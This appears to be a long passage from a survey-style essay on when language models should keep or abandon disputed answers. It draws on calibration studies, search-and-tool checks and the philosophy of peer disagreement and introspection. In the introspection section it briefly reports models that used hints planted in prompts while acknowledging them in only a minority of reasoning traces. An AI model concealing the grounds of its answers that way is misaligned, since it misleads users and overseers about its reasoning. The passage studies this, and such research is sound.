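Every question belongs to many classes, and a model's track record may differ between them. A question about the dose of a drug for a child with kidney disease is a medical question, a pharmacology question and an arithmetic problem. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. Cacioli faced it while building the atlas, and left out college medicine because it could have counted as either natural science or applied knowledge.

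The six fields also turned out to be loose groupings. The correlation between two subjects was 0.17 whether or not they shared a field, so models whose confidence worked well in one subject were no more likely to do well in others from the same field than in subjects from other fields. A model's record in accounting may therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust its confidence in law.

A narrower class is more relevant but provides less data. With 250 questions, a measured accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, and with 25 it has a margin of about 11. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticises another researcher for paying too little attention to how the precision of a base rate interacts with the choice of class.

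There is no general solution to the problem of choosing which class of questions to use for a model's track record. Developers should fix the classes in advance, because a model that could choose one after a user objected could always pick one where its record looks good. They should then use the narrowest class with enough checked answers.

### Records that don't carry over

MMLU questions come with four options, while users mostly ask open questions. A record can fail to carry over even between two tests of the same models. Cacioli compared the atlas with a separate set of 524 questions, on which 20 of the models had to keep or withdraw each answer, a choice closer to the one a model faces in a dispute. How well a model's confidence worked on one test didn't predict how well it worked on the other (rank correlation 0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers on the keep-or-withdraw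 test, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had a good AUROC (0.77). Three Gemma 3 models did acceptably on the keep-or-withdraw test, but their stated confidence on MMLU was close to useless.

Scoring errors can also make a model's track record misleading. In the first version of the atlas, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. Cacioli then found that the software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it couldn't find a number in the reply. On the 518 usable answers, the AUROC was 0.80. In the signal-detection study, the automatic marker often rejected right answers that came inside a longer sentence. After the correction, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence scores dropped from most informative of the four models' to third.

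A model's track record goes out of date when a new version is released. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.71 to 0.80 between Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. Gemma 4 corrected 83% of its predecessor's confident mistakes, but its confidence in its new mistakes averaged 91%. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of its predecessor's confident mistakes, but its average confidence in the rest fell from 89% to 81%. These changes justify more trust in Gemma 4's answers and in Opus 4.5's expressions of doubt, and neither could have been predicted from the older model's record. A record seems to last better when the model stays the same. When GLM-5 retook the test three months later, 98.5% of its answers to the shared questions got the same mark.

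### Hard questions behind a good average

A model's high average accuracy in a field can hide lower accuracy on hard questions, which users may dispute most. Suppose a model is right on 99% of the easy four-fifths of questions and 79% of the hard fifth, for an average of 95%. If users are twice as likely to dispute wrong answers, the average implies that a disputed answer has a 90% chance of being right, but on a hard question the chance is 65%.

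A model's consistency doesn't always show which questions are hard, because it can be as consistent about a misconception as about a fact. A developer could sort past questions by how often several different models got them wrong, and keep a separate record for each level of difficulty. But the developer would then have to estimate the difficulty of a new question before knowing its answer. Checking a sample of disputed answers in each field avoids that step, because hard questions make up about the same share of the sample as of all disputed questions in the field.

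## Checking a disputed answer with search and tools

A track record shows how often a model is right about contracts, but not whether it is right about the contract in dispute. Two friends who disagree about a restaurant bill would do better to use a calculator than to estimate each other's reliability. Similarly, a chatbot with search and a code interpreter can often check its answer, so it could treat an objection as a reason to do so before deciding whether to keep the answer.

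### Checks that settle a question and checks that add testimony

Some checks settle a dispute by computation. If a user disputes the product of two large numbers, the model can compute it, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or memory. Running a program or a proof checker works the same way, but either can test the wrong thing. A program can run without errors and compute the wrong quantity, and a proof checker confirms only the formal statement it receives, which may not match the user's question.

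A search usually adds testimony, meaning that somebody wrote that the claim is true. The writer may be mistaken, out of date or copying another page. Search is also a weak check on misconceptions, because it may return the same websites from which the model learned a popular falsehood. Whether a source is only testimony or can nearly settle the question depends on the dispute. Opening a statute comes close to settling a dispute about its wording, but a blog post about the statute is only testimony.

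### Whether retrieved evidence corrects errors

Tran tested retrieval on errors that remained after the user asked the question again. Qwen 2.5 7B made 81 such errors. Repeating the question further, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. When Tran let the model abstain, it abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly.

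Tran then showed four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters one sentence each, which a keyword search had picked from documents about the question. The models corrected 22% to 27% of the errors when shown the top-ranked sentence. They corrected 67% to 76% with the best sentence that contained the right answer, and at most 12% (16% under another scoring method) with the best sentence that lacked it.

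Models also gave up between 22% and 70% of their correct answers when Tran showed them sentences that didn't contain the answer. A sentence that doesn't mention an answer is hardly evidence against it, so most of these changes were probably unjustified.

The successful repairs don't show that the models evaluated the evidence well. In Tran's other tests, Qwen 2.5 7B adopted a user's wrong answers about as readily as right ones, so a false sentence might have been just as persuasive.

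In a follow-up test on trivia questions, showing Llama 3 8B only passages that contained the right answer reduced the harm that retrieval did to its answers from 18% to 4%. This filter requires knowing the right answer in advance, which would make the search unnecessary. When the filter instead kept passages that contained the model's own answer, the models corrected only 2% to 12% of their errors. This is probably because passages that give the right answer seldom also mention the model's wrong one, so the filter would discard the passages that could correct the model and keep those that repeated its error.

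If the user disputing an answer has proposed another, a developer could include passages that mention either one. The model would then have evidence for both answers but would still have to choose between them.

### How search and code affect confidence

*DualStake* (2026) notes that the calibration of research agents, which search repeatedly before they answer, has received relatively little attention. The clearest comparison of tools comes from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, who tested Qwen 2.5 3B without tools, with a prompt to use them, and after training to use them. The table shows its average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions:

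| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| MATH-500, code | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| AIME 2024, code | 97% | 92% | 87% |

Using search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while using code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives visible signs of failure, such as error messages, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats finding material as finding the answer.

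On Natural Questions, search raised accuracy from 16% to 43%, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank. But the model became more confident in its remaining errors, and a confidence-based norm would have it defend those answers. The model was still at least 87% confident in its wrong answers when it used code.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; latest tests August 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models. On questions about established facts, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 76% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73% to 87%, but calibration got worse for both models and for two smaller ones. The size of that effect is doubtful, because Kale reports a calibration error of 17 points for GPT-5 and describes it as overconfidence, but a model that is right 91% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 9 points on average.

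Searching can also make people more confident but less accurate. On one task in *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), the share of participants with the right answer fell from 64% to 36% after they searched, while their confidence rose.

Training can reduce a model's overconfidence after a search, but the wrong reward can also lower its accuracy. Xuan and colleagues tried the reward from Damani and colleagues, which subtracts a squared penalty for miscalibration. On Natural Questions, it cut the small model's ECE from 0.53 to 0.09 but also cut its accuracy from 43% to 22%. This reward gives right and wrong answers the same score when the model states zero confidence, so a model can avoid the penalty by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With a reward that is always higher for right answers, accuracy was 46% and ECE fell to 0.30.

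### Searching for support

A check is less useful if the disputed answer determines what the model looks for. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions about invented people and events, with a small collection of documents to search. Some documents supported the right answer and others a wrong one. In one version, the user added a wrong guess, said they weren't sure and asked the model to check.

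The table shows how far this lowered accuracy, the chance that the model's searches returned any document against the guess, and the chance that it opened one, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy | Search found opposing evidence | Model opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
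| Claude Opus 5 | no detected effect | no detected effect | no detected effect |

The two OpenAI models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it, and GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 were unaffected. When the models stated a guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

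The OpenAI models may not have been trying to confirm the guess. The search tool matched keywords, so including the suggested name in a query would bring up documents that mentioned it. The results would be equally one-sided either way. A developer could test whether searching with only the original question, without the model's answer or the user's, reduces this bias. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same kind of bias in a task where models propose a hypothesis and choose which evidence to test, so the bias can affect how models gather evidence as well as how they read it.

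Xiao and Yu also told the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis. This raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points and GLM-5's by 30. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so finding opposing evidence isn't enough if the model misjudges it.

A model's own earlier mistake can have a similar effect. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, put a model's wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages that contained the right one. Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters, was right 73% of the time without the earlier answer, 57% when it appeared as the model's confident reply, and 40% when a user insisted on it. The user's insistence reduced gpt-oss-120B's accuracy from 95% to 82%, but the model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.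 Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 lost less than four points in either case.

When the models had to search for themselves, Pagadala and colleagues placed a page with the right answer at the top of the first results. Nemotron and Qwen3.5 opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of these attempts. In 19 of 51 attempts where the decisive passage was already in its prompt, Nemotron still kept searching until it reached the 20-round limit, and then gave no answer.

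### When a check is worth its cost

If a check takes little effort and settles the question, the model can check every disputed answer, and its confidence hardly matters. Otherwise, it has to weigh the effort involved and the chance that the check will mislead it.

Let p be the chance that the disputed answer is right, u the share of wrong answers that a check corrects, h the share of right answers that it overturns, and c the cost of checking as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Compared with keeping the answer, the expected gain from checking is:

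gain = (1 − p) × u − p × h − c

This is positive when:

p < (u − c) / (u + h)

The next table uses invented rates and a cost of 0.05. The last column gives the equivalent confidence before the objection, assuming that users are twice as likely to dispute a wrong answer as a right one:

| Check | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Pays if chance of being right is below | Equivalent confidence before the objection |
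|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation that settles the matter | 100% | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| Good search | 70% | 5% | 87% | 93% |
| Poor search | 25% | 20% | 44% | 62% |

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right, and at that level a good search isn't worth the time. If a user's objection then lowers the chance to 82%, the search becomes worthwhile. So an objection can be a good reason to check an answer even when it is too weak to justify abandoning the answer.

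A poor search isn't worth running on that answer even after the objection. Even if the search took no time or compute, it would overturn more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, unless the chance of the answer being right was below 56%. The model can also withdraw an answer that is probably wrong, an option the formula leaves out.

The rule works only as well as the model estimates p. If a model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, as GPT-5.1's did in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model will choose which answers to check almost at random.

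Models don't reliably follow such a rule on their own. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models a choice between answering a question themselves and consulting an expert for a score penalty. At the largest penalty, a correct answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model, yet the models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of trials. When there was no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by at least 42 percentage points, but no model's rate rose by more than 6.

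In a separate trivia test, You and colleagues used an outside rule to choose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing their expected scores. The rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did no worse when it used the model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in each answer. A developer may therefore be able to decide when to check an answer from the model's past accuracy alone, at least where its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right.

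*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested a model that answers when its confidence reaches 70% and otherwise retrieves more evidence, up to three times. When the rule used its raw stated confidence, Mistral Small 4 answered nearly every HotpotQA question without retrieving anything and was right 42% of the time. With calibrated confidence, it answered only 56% of the questions but got 83% of those right. On a harder set, it answered just 7%, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 16% to 3%.

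Always retrieving three times had the highest accuracy, 83% on the first set and 55% on the second. The researcher made sure the retrieved material included supporting passages, so a real search would do worse. But if searches use few resources and the sources are good, always searching can work better than using the model's confidence to decide when to search.

Calibration also doesn't show when to stop searching because, as Chhikara points out, a model's confidence can indicate the risk of answering now but not how much another search would help. An answer with 50% confidence may need one more document, or no useful document may exist. By the third retrieval, a calibration correction fitted before any retrieval made confidence less accurate than no correction did, for all three models in the study. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that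 agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, although it could still help rank their answers.

Checking makes confidence in the first answer less important, but the developer then needs to know how reliable the check and its sources are. When Kale asked models about facts that had changed since their training, poor queries and poor sources caused most of the failures after a search. The models seldom misused good evidence once they had found it.

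### Disputes that a check can't resolve

Search can't settle some disputes, such as whether a novel is good, whether a policy is fair or what a user's sister meant by a remark. It can only supply relevant facts and other people's opinions. Sometimes a search shows only that experts disagree, which is a reason for a confident model to become less confident.

Forecasts are a clearer case, because they have right answers that nobody can check yet. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to forecast the outcomes of 150 questions on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Each model made forecasts at five times before the outcome, with and without search. Search improved every model's overall score but lowered performance in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched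 the market without search but did far worse when it used search.

The market can serve as the other party in a disagreement. When Claude's forecast differed from the market's by more than 20 points, Claude's was better 81% of the time if the market's forecast was close to 50%, but only 20% of the time if the market gave one outcome a probability above 90%. Claude would have done well to keep its forecast in the first case and defer to the market in the second, and it could have told the two apart without knowing the outcome.

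### Holding firm after a check

If the model searches after an objection, finds support for its answer and keeps it, it has held firm partly because of new evidence. Suppose a search finds support for 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For the answer whose chance of being right fell from 90% to 82%, a supporting result raises that chance to 96%. Both a conciliatory norm and a steadfast norm would then permit the model to keep its answer.

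The increase is that large only if the search is unbiased. If the model puts its own answer into the query and so finds support for 80% of its wrong answers, the same result raises the chance only to 84%. Christensen's Independence principle is useful in practice because evidence that the model found by assuming its answer was right can do little to show that the answer is right.

The two norms differ over what a model may do without checking its answer. A model that refuses to run an easy, reliable check because it is already confident is steadfast in the strict sense, and the evidence on calibration does little to justify that refusal. The steadfast norm is easier to defend when a check is impossible or would take more effort than it is worth. In those cases, the model has to rely on its original grounds and its track record. After a successful check, it can show the user the calculation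 or the source, which also gives the user a reason to reconsider.

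## Whether holding firm requires access to one's own grounds

When a model can't check a disputed answer, it has to rely on whatever originally supported the answer. That support may be good even if the model can't tell that it is. Lackey's norm requires justified confidence, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent in this position has it.

Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer could find by reflection, such as a reason or a memory of having checked. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by facts the believer is unaware of, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. Suppose two people glance at identical watches, one of which works and one of which stopped an hour ago, and neither has any reason for suspicion. An internalist would call their beliefs about the time equally justified, while an externalist could say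 that only the person with the working watch has a justified belief.

A model can satisfy an internalist norm for holding firm only if it can examine its own grounds. If the norm is externalist, calibration data could settle whether the model satisfies it, even if the model knows nothing about those data.

### Lackey's examples and their counterparts in a model

Personal information makes Lackey's norm look internalist. In one of her cases, you see a friend eating lunch at your table, and your roommate says that nobody is there. You know that you have never hallucinated, you haven't been drinking or taking drugs, and your contact lenses are in. You don't know as much about your roommate. An agent without this kind of knowledge would have no symmetry breaker, however reliable it was.

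But Lackey's treatment of the case is partly externalist. Suppose someone has secretly given your roommate a drug that causes hallucinations without any noticeable signs. Lackey grants that your roommate is subjectively as reasonable as you are, but holds that your belief is better justified because it came from seeing and your roommate's came from hallucinating. The worry is that your roommate could cite the same personal information as you, and that you can't rule out having been drugged yourself.

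Lackey wrote about people, so any counterparts for a language model are guesses. These seem the most natural:

| What a person may know | Possible counterpart | How a model could find out |
|---|---|---|
| I'm awake and not exhausted | The conversation isn't so long that performance suffers | From the length of the transcript |
| I'm sober | Nobody has altered its internal states or made its word choice unusually random | From its developer, or by detecting the change |
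| I was paying attention | It read the whole document or worked through the problem | From its reasoning and tool records |
| I'm being sincere | Its answer matches what its reasoning supports | By comparing the two |

Lackey's symmetry breaker requires only that you know more about your own condition than about the other person's. Most of this knowledge doesn't require introspection, just as you don't need introspection to know that your contact lenses are in. Since a chatbot usually knows almost nothing about its user's condition, a few facts about itself from its developer might be enough to break the symmetry.

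The bigger problem is that these facts don't rule out many of the errors models make. Models often give wrong answers while working normally, because they have learned a misconception or never learned the fact. In the restaurant example, perfect personal information added only half a percentage point for someone who made ordinary slips 5% of the time. A model with a similar error rate would gain about as little from knowing that it was working normally.

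### Kelly's argument for firmness without access

On Kelly's right-reasons view, holding firm does not require personal information. Kelly is responding to the symmetry argument that two peers have the same evidence and equal ability, so neither seems entitled to favour their own verdict, and a neutral outsider would give both verdicts equal weight.

Kelly accepts that the peers are symmetrical before they look at the evidence. But if one then judges it correctly and the other doesn't, that is a relevant difference between them. Insisting that they are still symmetrical assumes that the quality of their reasoning doesn't count, which is the point in dispute. The one who judged correctly needn't think the other is a worse judge in general, since one of two equally strong chess players can still win a game decisively.

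Kelly also argues that who disagrees with you can be an accident. Suppose philosophers are evenly divided over a puzzle until a tyrant kills everyone on one side. The survivors all agree, but the arguments for their view are no better than before. Or suppose everyone who studied the puzzle happened to find the same side convincing. A student should surely draw the same conclusion from the same arguments whether the community is divided or unanimous. On this view, only the dissenters' reasons can threaten your belief, and you have already considered those.

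Counting a peer's opinion as well might therefore mean counting the same evidence twice. An insurer uses a driver's age as a sign of recklessness, but if it knew exactly how reckless the driver was, age would add nothing. Kelly doesn't treat this argument as decisive. Kelly adds that even if opinions do count, yours and your peer's support opposite conclusions, and the original evidence still favours whoever judged it correctly.

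In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly later retreated from part of this. Suppose a mathematician finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture, but colleague after colleague independently declares it unsound. The mathematician is right, but would be unreasonable to stay practically certain. If many rejections should lower the mathematician's confidence, the first should lower it a little. Kelly also came to think that adding opposing opinions increases the share of the total evidence that favours suspending judgment, so the opinions don't simply cancel out. On the revised view, whether a belief is reasonable depends partly, but not entirely, on judging the evidence correctly.

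Kelly compares the mathematician to someone who weighs two job offers while drunk. Even if the reasoning is flawless, the person should have less confidence in it because they have evidence that they are impaired. Likewise, on the revised view, a model that learns it is malfunctioning should become less confident. The argument about access concerns a different case, in which the model has no information about whether it is impaired.

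### The objection that the view offers no guidance

Suppose your thermometer reads 68 degrees and a friend's equally reliable one reads 72. This time yours is working and your friend's isn't, but you can't tell. Favouring yours would be unreasonable, and a critic of Kelly can say the same about judgments. If you can't tell when you have judged the evidence correctly, you can't use a rule that permits only correct judges to hold firm to decide whether to do so.

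The first of Kelly's two replies is that peers who have explained their reasons to each other have, in effect, opened both thermometers and looked inside. This helps only if they can recognise a fault.

The second reply is that someone who judges the evidence correctly usually does have access to their grounds. If you believe something because you recognise that the evidence supports it, you are also justified in thinking that the evidence supports it. A peer who is mistaken only thinks they recognise that the evidence supports their view, so you are better justified than they are about both the question and the evidence. Recognising what the evidence supports can't always depend on further evidence. For example, you can recognise that your total evidence supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon, even though you have no further evidence to confirm this. Good and bad reasoning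 may feel the same, but Kelly denies that this makes their conclusions equally justified.

Researchers can partly test Kelly's reply on language models. If a model that judges correctly is usually better placed to recognize that it has, some signal should separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The strength of such signals has varied widely, from barely better than chance for GPT-5.1 to nearly perfect for DeepSeek Flash on a small set of trivia questions. Kelly's reply may therefore fit some models on some questions and hardly fit others.

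Kelly could insist that a correct judge is better justified even when no signal shows that the judge is correct. But a model that tried to follow the right-reasons view would in practice hold firm whenever it was confident. Like Lackey's norm, the view therefore works better for evaluating a model's decision to hold firm than for helping the model make that decision.

### What models can detect about themselves

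A model's internal confidence affects its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then asked them again with a fifth option to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they would abstain in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as other factors that might explain abstention, such as the question's topic or how easily a search could find relevant text.

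To show that confidence affected whether Gemma abstained, the researchers steered its hidden states, much as Kumaran did in the commit-or-abstain experiment. They derived the steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct so that accuracy could not explain the difference between the two sets. Gemma abstained less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence.

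But a system can use a signal without knowing whether to trust it. A thermostat turns on the heating when its sensor reads low, but it has no access to evidence that the sensor works. Internalists require access to something closer to that evidence.

Researchers who study introspection look for what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing your own mental states that isn't available to anyone else. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. Researchers usually test a language model for this kind of access by checking whether it can predict or describe itself better than another model can predict or describe it.

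The results conflict. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues asked models about language, for example whether a sentence was grammatical, and found that a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

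Song and colleagues also tested whether models might have something like a person's knowledge that they are sober. Earlier research had found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, in the tests by Song and colleagues, models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'. The models seem to have relied on clues in the text that anyone could read.

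These negative results weaken Lackey's norm less than they might seem to, because her symmetry breaker doesn't require privileged access. Privileged access means being able to know more about yourself than an observer can, while the symmetry breaker requires only that you know more about yourself than about the person who disagrees. Someone who realises they are drunk by hearing their own slurred speech has no privileged access, since everyone else can hear it too, but still has relevant personal information. A model that infers its temperature from its own odd wording is in a similar position.

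Similarly, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that architecture is why a model trained to explain its own internal states does so better than another model trained to explain them. Each model already works in its own internal format, which another model would have to learn to translate. That may be a good reason not to call the ability introspection in the psychological sense, but the model still has the information.

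The most relevant positive evidence comes from concept injection, in which researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's hidden state and ask whether the model notices anything unusual. Christensen's drug trial suggested a similar test, impairing an agent without telling it. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) found that large language models detect some of these injections. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, so the model couldn't have inferred the change from the text. It also identified internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and where in the text it locates that change.

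Detecting a planted concept is very different from detecting a bad judgment. When a model learned a misconception in training, nothing was planted, and its internal state may show nothing unusual. Models also often fail to report what their answers are based on. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that when researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

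### Telling one's own answers from the user's

A more basic kind of self-knowledge is knowing which claims you came up with and which someone gave you. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested this in six open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. The models either received two words or received one and made up the second. They then had to say where the second word came from.

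When the question came straight after each pair, every model recognised all of its own words. Accuracy on supplied words varied, and in one version of the test it ranged from 48% for the smallest Gemma to 100% for Llama 3.3. In a second experiment, the models went through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about them:

| | Own words identified | Supplied words identified |
|---|---|---|
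| Without feedback | 38% | 76% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |

The average of the two columns is about 57% in both rows, hardly better than guessing. Without feedback, the models mostly defaulted to crediting the user. One version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. The models' confidence in these judgments also did not predict whether the judgments were right.

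Isolated words are probably easier to mix up than an answer with an argument behind it. People make the same kind of mistake, and often remember words they imagined as words they saw. But the failure matters in a long dispute, because a model that mistakes its own earlier guess for something the user said will treat one opinion as two independent ones that agree.

It would be unfair to require more of models than of people, whose self-knowledge is also in doubt. If holding firm required full access to one's grounds, hardly anyone could do it. Winokur (2022) describes a continuing dispute over whether people have any special way of knowing their own beliefs. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are unreliable even about their current experience, and often don't know whether they dream in colour.

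### When the developer holds the evidence

A developer could also use a model's track record to train it to keep disputed answers where the record is good and to check or withdraw them elsewhere. The model would then behave as a well-informed agent would, but without access to the reasons for doing so.

Kelly describes a machine with a similar role, though to make a different point. An engineer builds a device to forecast the weather and learns from long experience that when the device enters a certain state, rain follows 70% of the time. This record justifies the engineer in expecting rain when the device enters that state, even though the device has no access to the record.

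Whether the model would be justified depends on the older dispute. In an example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man called Truetemp has accurate beliefs about the temperature because a surgeon secretly implanted a device in his head. He doesn't know why he has these beliefs and has never checked them. The model is in Truetemp's position, with the developer as the surgeon. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, even though he is reliably right about it. A simple externalist would say that his beliefs are justified.

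Truetemp's position gets worse if a friend tells him that his estimate is ten degrees out. Some externalists accept that you lose your justification for a belief when you acquire a reason for doubt that you can't answer, and Truetemp can't answer his friend. Access to one's grounds may therefore matter more after an objection than before it. The developer can partly compensate by testing the model on real disputes, so that the policy already accounts for the evidence an objection provides. The test results then answer the doubt, although the model can't give that answer itself.

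People who rely on training they can't explain usually have evidence that their judgments are reliable, unlike Truetemp. Philosophers often cite chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex very quickly and supposedly can't say how. But an experienced sorter knows that instructors corrected her mistakes and that hatcheries keep paying for her results. If a visitor disputes one of her decisions, she can cite that record even though she can't access the grounds of the decision.

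That seems the right amount of access to require, because it gives an agent something to say to a person who disagrees, without demanding knowledge that people themselves lack. It is also easy to provide. A developer could tell the model that its disputed answers about drug interactions were right 92% of the time in tests. The model could then state its grounds for holding firm, and a user could question them. But the model would have to distinguish the developer's information from a user's false claim about its record, which is a harder version of the task that Ranjan and colleagues set.

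Access to its own condition would still help a model notice when its record doesn't apply. Suppose a model's disputed answers are right 95% of the time when it is working normally and 60% of the time when it is impaired. Suppose also that it detects 80% of impairments, with false alarms 2% of the time, and withdraws its answer whenever it detects one. If it is impaired in 5% of disputes, this raises the accuracy of the answers it keeps from 93% to 95%. If it is impaired in 30% of disputes, accuracy rises from about 85% to 92%. An equally accurate outside monitor would bring the same benefit, so the model doesn't need to detect impairments itself.
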